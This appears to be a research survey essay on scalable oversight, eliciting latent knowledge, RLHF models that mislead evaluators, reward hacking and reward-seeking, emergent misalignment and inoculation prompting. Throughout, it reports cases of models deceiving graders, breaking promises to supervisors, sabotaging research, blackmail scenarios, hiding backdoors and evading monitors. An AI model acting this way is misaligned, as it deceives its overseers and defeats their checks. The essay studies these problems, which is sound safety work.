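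A second observer might have written that function herself and proved it correct. She would then put X at 1 whatever the model estimates, so the equation would fail and the model wouldn't dominate anyone from her standpoint. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that E₁ must therefore know every fact the observer knows. A third observer, who suspects somebody tampered with the model, would expect a different table and might trust the programmer instead, even though the forecasts are the same in all three cases.

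Christiano considers this dependence a defect in the definition and hopes for a better one based on justified belief, though he notes that philosophers have long worked on that problem without enough success. For now, anyone who claims that a model is better informed than its grader should say who is judging and what they know. The definition is also very demanding because it covers every quantity. If a model knows more than its grader about code but less about customers, neither dominates the other, yet the model may still be able to fool her about code.

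### Grading an agent that knows more

Informed oversight is the problem of grading an agent well when the agent has information about its own work that would affect the grade. Suppose a model has to write original stories, and it copies one from an obscure book. The grader can't search every book ever printed. She gives the copied story 9 points and an original one 6, although she would have given the copy 0 if she had known where it came from. Training on these grades then makes the model more likely to copy.

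If the grader's beliefs dominated the model's, she would know about the copying whenever the model did. Since we trust her, the reward she gave a story would also be the value we expect it to have. We would then expect the story with the higher reward to be better, even if she couldn't write it herself.

It is hard to ensure that a grader knows everything the model knows, because people often want a model for knowledge they lack. Christiano's proposals give the grader help, such as AI debaters that train alongside the model and have access to its weights and activations. He doesn't expect these proposals to work without further ideas. The hardest cases are programs that a search has found simply because they predict well. The grader can't ignore what such a program implies about a new case, but there may be no argument for it that a person could follow.

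Even a dominant grader could lose occasionally, because a model might act on an assumption that she considers silly but that happens to be right. Christiano's condition implies only that we have no reason to expect this in advance. *Nuances with ascription universality* raises the separate problem that the relevant beliefs may belong to a system that helped to create the model. If an earlier version worked out that a certain trick gets past the grader, and training then turned the trick into a habit, the final model might use it without representing why it works, so a grader who knew everything the final model believed could still miss the trick.

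### Two reporters in a diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about this problem. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches through many plans, and people approve those whose predicted video shows the diamond staying on its pedestal. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

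The predictor seems to know about the picture. It has to compute something that varies with the picture, because it predicts that the camera will show a diamond when the thief puts one up and an empty pedestal when he doesn't. By one of Christiano's looser standards, this counts as a belief. The designers therefore add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenarios where people can be confident of the answer.

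The reporter can do well in at least two ways. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, and people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", the translator finds the diamond's position and works out which description fits. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

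Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and people label all of them correctly. Both reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, then match every label and have the same loss. If a hidden picture instead fools the labellers in 10 of the scenarios, the direct translator gives the true answers and so disagrees with 10 labels. The human simulator still matches all 1,000, so training favours it.

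Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because the problem is worrying enough without them. It resembles CoinRun, where two policies behave the same way in training but differently later. The CoinRun designers could distinguish the policies by moving the coin, because the game's code always records where it is. Here, though, the reporters give different answers in cases where the labellers can't tell what happened. Engineers could stage some thefts and label them from their own knowledge. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but only for tricks the engineers can think of and carry out.

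The designers could also try to penalise the human simulator directly. Its answers depend only on the video and the planned actions, so they could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers then vary with the state but are no more informative about the diamond.

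Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work even in the worst case, so a single plausible way to fail counts against a method. Their thought experiment doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce a human simulator. They also find it plausible at first sight that honest answers would generalise, since the predictor already models what is going on and translating that model may be the most natural way to answer.

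The problem can arise without tampering. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers evaluators who see only part of what happened and may therefore give more favorable feedback than the full facts justify.

### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to test whether a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets better at its task or only better at winning approval. RLHF usually involves collecting people's ratings, training a reward model to predict them, and then training the language model on the reward model's scores.

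In the first task, a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens. It picked one of two answers and argued for it. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of these arguments. Another was trained with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, a different model wrote Python programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest unit tests, out of 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing only two or three simple tests each.

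People judged the models' outputs before and after training, on 250 questions for each task, but graded nothing during it. They had the passage and three minutes for each reading question, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own inputs. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

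| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting careless.

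Like the middle-item function, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

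These results don't show that the models knew more than their evaluators. Their answers were hardly ever better than before, and a model can give a persuasive wrong answer without representing that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. Either the model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the detector couldn't find it.

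### Missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reading experiment's code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check the argument against the text.

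They reran the experiment with the general reward model and the original settings, and again the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer language model with a context window long enough for the full passages, gave those passages to both models, and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own experiments counts against this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too. They also tested only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators.

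In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long articles. That fairly describes hurried graders, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't see the passage either. If the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognise it, training can improve little except the model's style. The reading results therefore show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, and they are poor evidence about RLHF in general.

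The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length, which might have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say that commercial systems trained on users' feedback have done so.

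### A strong student with a weak teacher

Graders' mistakes don't always carry over to the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors and a strong one to stand in for a future system with more knowledge than its supervisors. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by a far less capable model, at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 wasn't given the true labels, but on language tasks it did considerably better than the weaker model.

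They measured this by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if trained on true labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half of the gap, which was the typical result. An extra loss term that encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions, even where they differed from the labels, raised the typical share to nearly 80%, which would be about 84% correct in this example.

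A student can beat its teacher if it can't easily reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. A set of labels can be treated as a point in space. If the teacher's labels miss the truth by 3 units in a direction that the student can imitate and by 4 units in a perpendicular direction that it can't, the teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A student that fits these labels as closely as possible copies only the first mistake, so its squared error is 9. The improvement of 16 equals the squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) argues more generally that the student's gain is roughly equal to the amount by which it disagrees with its teacher.

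The same example shows that the method would fail when the student can imitate its supervisor's mistakes, because it keeps any mistake it can imitate. A more capable student can presumably imitate more of them. A small model's errors may look like noise to GPT-4, but people's errors often follow a pattern. For instance, people prefer confident answers and overlook the same kinds of bugs. A model that has read a lot of human writing could learn to predict those errors, which is what a human simulator does.

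Burns and colleagues found that weak supervision worked poorly for training ChatGPT's reward models, their task closest to RLHF. None of their methods worked consistently across settings, and they presented the methods as proofs of concept. But the experiment does establish that a model can end up with more knowledge than its supervisor's labels convey. GPT-4 presumably had most of that knowledge already, since it had learned from far more text than its supervisor, and the weak labels mainly showed which task to apply it to.

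### Oversight across capability gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much weaker a supervisor can be than the model it oversees. They used games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading oversight. They rated every model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) and d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena.

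They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, then rise with general ability, and level off once models play it perfectly. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fit this pattern. A weaker supervisor that has reached the upper plateau is no worse than a stronger one, so it matters a great deal which tasks have a plateau the supervisor can reach.

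The results were less clear-cut in the four main games. In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates villagers while the others try to identify the culprit through discussion. General ability helped the villagers more than the culprit. In Wargames, a model playing an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while another monitors it. General ability improved the monitor's performance but not the escapee's. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. General ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who plays the Guard.

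Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If the Houdini's general rating is 500 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard is 300 points behind in the game and wins about 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step covers 250 points, so each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins about 43% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%. With three steps, it falls back to about 16%, because a third step also has to succeed.

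With the best number of steps for each game, the calculated success rate of oversight across a 400-point gap was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

These rates are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, not measured in games played across such a gap. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis hardly won more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The Wargames result depends on a third model that narrates the story and decides who won, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The calculation also assumes that a model that has passed inspection will be a loyal supervisor at the next step. The ranking of the games is probably more informative than the percentages, since newer models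 have long overtaken the ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Many people would object that a grader doesn't need to know as much as the model, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find.

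The objection is partly right for ordinary code. One counterexample is enough to show that the middle-item function is wrong, such as the list [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. But approving the function requires concluding that no counterexample exists, which a handful of passed tests can't establish. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong ones.

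Backdoor Code seems to support the objection better, since a Guard generally had the advantage over a Houdini of similar ability. But that advantage partly reflects how hard sabotage is. Houdinis often failed because they couldn't write a backdoor that worked and still passed the program's ordinary tests. Once they had a working backdoor, more capable Houdinis were no better at getting it past the Guard. The backdoors were also confined to single short programs, and Engels and colleagues say many would have been obvious to a person.

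Whether a grader can check an answer about a long text depends on how much time the grader has. In the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers, so checking was possible. But the evaluators had only three minutes, and to finish an average passage in that time they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time.

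Debate is meant to make such tasks easier to check. If one debater defends the median function and the other produces the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the judge only has to work out one median. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, more capable judges reached the right verdict more often on three of four sets of questions. On the main set, which tests common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. These results are encouraging, but a more capable judge might also know more of the answers without a debate. Debate also needs an opponent who can find the flaw and will point it out, and two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

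In the diamond vault example, checking isn't easier, because the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. People couldn't tell the difference by watching it for longer.

Training can also make a task harder to check. The programming evaluators rejected about 70% of the wrong programs before the model trained on the two easy tests and about 52% afterwards, even though they were working slightly harder by then.

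## Models that know what their grader rewards and what their developers want

The trained models in Wen and colleagues' study got more wrong programs past their evaluators without necessarily knowing anything about those evaluators. A capable language model may know a good deal about its grader, because it has read about unit tests, benchmarks and reinforcement learning, and it can often guess how a grading program will score its answer. It can also have beliefs about the specification and about what its developers intend. Even in a task as small as writing the median function, these three kinds of belief can favour different answers.

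Suppose the test program has a flaw and counts an answer as correct whenever the process running the model's code and the three checks ends without reporting an error. Code that ends the process before the first check then earns a 1, even though it breaks the written rule that an answer has to pass the three tests. The middle-item function satisfies that rule and also earns a 1. The correct median function earns a 1 too, and it is the only one of the three that the company would want to give its customers. A model might know what the grader accepts, what the rule requires and what the company wants, but the reward would not show which of these it had acted on.

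The model can also be wrong about any of them. If it mistakenly believes that the tests include lists of even length, it will write the correct function even when it is only trying to pass.

Quitting early is a clear case of reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as maximizing a proxy for the objective while degrading or bypassing the objective. A model can do this without knowing that it has a grader. For example, a program trained on a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

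Reward-seeking is about why a model acts as it does. Højmark and colleagues define it as how far a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The boat program was not reward-seeking. A model that wrote the correct median function only because it expected thorough tests would be reward-seeking, even though it had hacked nothing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

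A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, much as two goals did in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs. If a model keeps its promises because it thinks the grader rewards honesty, it should keep them less often once it thinks the grader rewards something else.

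A capable model may suspect a test if the prompt states the grader's preference. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader and the user wanted different styles of code, it decided it was being tested and wrote the code the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change the model's belief about what graders reward. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, news articles and internal memos that took some invented claim for granted, then trained the model under study to predict this text. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on it, so that the model under study would have no behaviour to copy.

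Their first version of the experiment failed because it changed beliefs about only one party at a time. They had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please OpenAI's leadership. It then learned from the documents that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and started using list comprehensions, so its change in style did not reveal whom it was trying to please.

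In the final version, each set of documents gives two parties opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learns from documents with the preferences swapped. Let R(G wants f, D wants not-f) be how often the model's work has some feature f when it believes that the grader G wants f and the developers D want the opposite. The measure is

R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f).

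The measure is positive for a model that favors what the grader rewards, negative for one that favors what the developers want, and zero for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues used the same number of documents for each party, about 4,600, and nearly the same amount of text.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

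### A promise to a supervisor

They then applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe a model that OpenAI released.

In the main test of honesty, the model has to finish a coding task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

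| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise far more often in the first condition than in the second, the opposite of what a model that followed the leadership would have done. Its odds of breaking the promise were about 6.7 to 1 in the first condition and 1 to 10 in the second, so swapping the two preferences changed the odds by a factor of about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap between conditions than the early one on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

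In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, described its plan as explicit deception, and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way. But in this case at least, the model was aware of what its developers wanted when it lied.

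The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before any fine-tuning on documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed this rate, while learning that the grader rewards honesty stopped most of the lying. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, probably because they mentioned honesty and promises so often. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

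To test whether the late checkpoint had simply become more responsive to anything it had read, Højmark and colleagues measured three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks at four checkpoints. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over users, leadership and EU law grew in each case during training. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or mixed on others.

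The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack by editing test files to pass coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader on the choice between list comprehensions and ordinary loops rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models changed how they built lists.

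The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Nearly every figure comes from one fine-tuned copy per condition. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the rates stayed within six points of each other, but the repeats shared most of their documents. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended belief, and a model that showed no gap might have failed to recall the documents while working. These limitations don't easily explain the 78-point gap on the promise task, but they leave open how a model with safety training would behave.

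### Hacking a test and wanting reward

Turner holds that a trained model does not come to want reward, and he has defended this view against results like these by distinguishing two things people call "reward hacking." One is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into the code. The other is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. His 2022 essay was about the second, and he says nearly all the hacking people have observed is of the first kind. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

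Turner would count a model as a reward optimizer if it reliably chose getting reward over finishing the task when it couldn't do both. Code that exits before the tests run is weak evidence of this, because the model may have learned to treat passing the tests as success. The model's stated reasoning can be ambiguous too. If it writes that some action will get a higher reward, "reward" may be a loose term for doing well, or a word it picked up from text about AI. The model may also be pursuing reward only as a means to something else.

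The o3 results show more than ordinary hacking, because the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. They still don't contradict Turner, because Højmark and colleagues' measure can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval in itself or uses it to get something else, such as protection from being modified. They call both reward-seeking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is METR's report on the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt's summary of it describes days of coordinated work on tricking an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

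In 2022, Turner thought that a system would form its main goals before it had any concept of reward. He now accepts that language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, and he thinks it more likely than before that a model could come to pursue reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

### Rewarding a model for breaking rules it knows

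Developers can also teach a model its specification directly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model above, to follow a written constitution. Its five rules included avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation, preferring certain cheeses, and preferring American companies. The last two made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The original model rarely showed these preferences, while the trained versions almost always did.

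The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm. The grader rewarded answers to harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalised answers to harmful requests written plainly. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. The models with a constitution reached 60% by then, and about the same rate as the original after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but they still reached 65%.

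In 92% of their harmful answers, the models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, so they had not simply forgotten the rule. In one case, the reasoning was that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring refusals close to their earlier level.

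Khursheed and colleagues found much the same when they trained models in coding environments that could be hacked. On tests that contradict the task and can only be passed by hacking, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution learned to hack too. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference. In both experiments, training moved the models' behaviour towards what the grader rewarded even though they had learned the contents of the specification.

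### Telling a model that it may hack

Learning to reward hack can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in exploitable coding environments from the company's real training. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended during training to be better aligned than they were. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind.

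MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies, and the most reliable was inoculation prompting. They kept the environments and rewards the same and added a statement to the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they did not become misaligned more broadly.

Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The prompt hinted that the model could pass by ending the program before the checks or by writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. These models then faced other situations, including one where the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law, and another where it can use blackmail to stop its company from installing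 a system that would detect misalignment.

Models that learned to hack without being told it was allowed scored worse on these evaluations than models that never learned to hack. The researchers trained other models with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", or one like it. These models hacked just as much in training but scored about the same as the models that never learned to hack.

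Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in their own replication. On average, misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack. But most of their evaluations showed little misalignment, and they agreed with a commenter that the results were too noisy to conclude much from.

#### Why the prompt changes what training strengthens

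A small model like the earlier ones shows how permission could limit what a model learns. The logit z = w₁ + w₂x now sets the probability of hacking, where x is 1 if the prompt permits hacking and 0 if it doesn't. If w₁ starts at −4 and w₂ at 6, the model initially hacks about 2% of the time without permission and 88% with it.

If training rewards hacking and the prompt doesn't permit it, x is 0 and only w₁ changes. By the time z reaches 4, w₁ is 4 and the model hacks 98% of the time without permission. If the prompt does permit hacking, z starts at 2 and has to rise by only 2 to reach 4. Each step changes both weights equally, so w₁ ends at −3 and w₂ at 7. After this training, the model hacks about 5% of the time without permission.

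The prompt has to be one that the model would act on anyway. If w₂ had started at 1, z would have had to rise from −3 to 4. That would have brought w₁ to −0.5, and the model would have hacked 38% of the time when it didn't have permission.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in models that learned from written examples. Developers usually try to improve the grader until it matches their instructions. Wichers and colleagues instead changed the instructions to match the flawed training signal. They trained one model only on solutions that hack, with prompts that asked, for example, for code that works on the given test and fails on everything else. With two of the four prompts they tried, the trained model later wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so using different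 prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit.

In four of the five cases, prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out any hacking before training, perhaps because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

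### Where the meaning of a reward lies

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models learned different things from the same hack depending on whether they had permission to use it, even though it earned the same reward either way. The difference must therefore come from the prompt, together with what the models already associated with hacking.

Jose and Stastny suggest that ordinary text links reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, so a model rewarded for cheating may become more like a character who cheats. If the prompt says the hack is welcome, a model that does it is just following instructions. This is plausible, but the permission may also affect the model in ways a person reading it would not expect. In an experiment on flattery by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

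If the meaning of a reward depends on what the model believes about hacking, then changing that belief before training should change the meaning without changing the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this view. It spoke well of hacking when asked, defended it in debates, and approved more of its own hacks.

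It then learned to hack without an inoculation prompt, and became more misaligned than hackers that had never trained on the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores with probability 1/126, or about 0.008, since there are 126 equally likely ways to pick four of the nine scores.

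Jose and Stastny's second set of documents did influence later learning. They said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can add a new association more easily than override one established in pretraining.

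That explanation is tentative, because the experiments covered only one base model and one training environment. The documents about helpful hacking had also made the model somewhat more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, and may have strengthened the link they were meant to break. A larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

The model's belief met some of the conditions in the opening section better than others. It guided what the model said about hacking, even under challenge, but didn't control what the model learned from being rewarded for hacking. An inoculation prompt puts the permission in the model's context each time it acts, which may be why the permission had more influence than a general opinion. Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs with the same kind of documents, but this problem affects their results less because they observed behaviour straight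 after the fine-tuning, with no further reinforcement learning, and the beliefs clearly affected what the late checkpoint did.

Training a model with permission in the prompt can make it misbehave under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that training with this prompt reduces misalignment in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one. In the small model above, suppose a new prompt resembles the permission closely enough to make x equal to 0.5. Training with permission raises the probability of hacking under that prompt from 27% to 62%, although the probability with no such prompt is still only 5%.

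### Describing a flawed reward from its rollouts

Developers can write an inoculation prompt only if they know which hack to permit. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, try to identify the hack from the training run. They first needed rewards with known flaws, so they made a true and a misspecified reward for each of three tasks.

In one task, the model divides a score of 1 between two responses that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Claude. The true reward is highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward is highest when Gemini gets 0.9. Each reward is 1 minus half the total distance between the model's split and the highest-scoring split. An even split gets 1 from the true reward and 1 − (0.4 + 0.4)/2, or 0.6, from the misspecified one, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gets the reverse. In another task,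 the misspecified reward is higher for answers that exceed the stated word limit, and in the third, it is higher for code that passes some of the tests but fails at least one.

Models trained on the misspecified rewards hacked in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the true rewards. Yan and Hewitt gave a second language model the task, the stated intent and the first model's written reasoning, and asked whether the first model was pursuing that intent. The second model caught only 18% of the hacks. For example, a model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times the limit. Unlike the o3 checkpoint that deliberated about its grader, these models mostly did what the reward favoured without mentioning it. We can't tell from the reasoning alone whether they represented the reward in some other way.

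Yan and Hewitt call their remedy reward description training. They first collect the model's rollouts (its complete attempts at a task) from different stages of an ordinary training run. They select the five prompts whose rollouts varied most in reward, show a language model a range of good and bad scores for each, and ask it for eight possible descriptions of what earns a high reward. They then put each description into the prompt of the original, untrained model and keep the one that raises that model's reward the most. This step doesn't require knowing the true reward.

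Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the rollouts for each prompt include the description, but the model learns from all of them as if the description were absent. It therefore learns to mention the rewarded behaviour in its reasoning without a reminder. According to the description for the coding task, the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

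With this training, the monitoring model caught 85% of hacks. The models still hacked in 79% of their answers, so the method mainly makes hacking easier to detect. Yan and Hewitt did not test whether it also encourages reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, but it may, since it trains a model to consider what the grader rewards and act accordingly.

The method can describe what a reward favours, but not whether the developers wanted it. For the true reward in the judging task, it correctly identified the best answer as close to a tie, regardless of the quality of the responses. The models trained on this reward repeated the idea in their reasoning, and the monitor often flagged them as hacking, even though they were doing what Yan and Hewitt intended. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that people liked equally, but this information was not in the rollouts or their scores.
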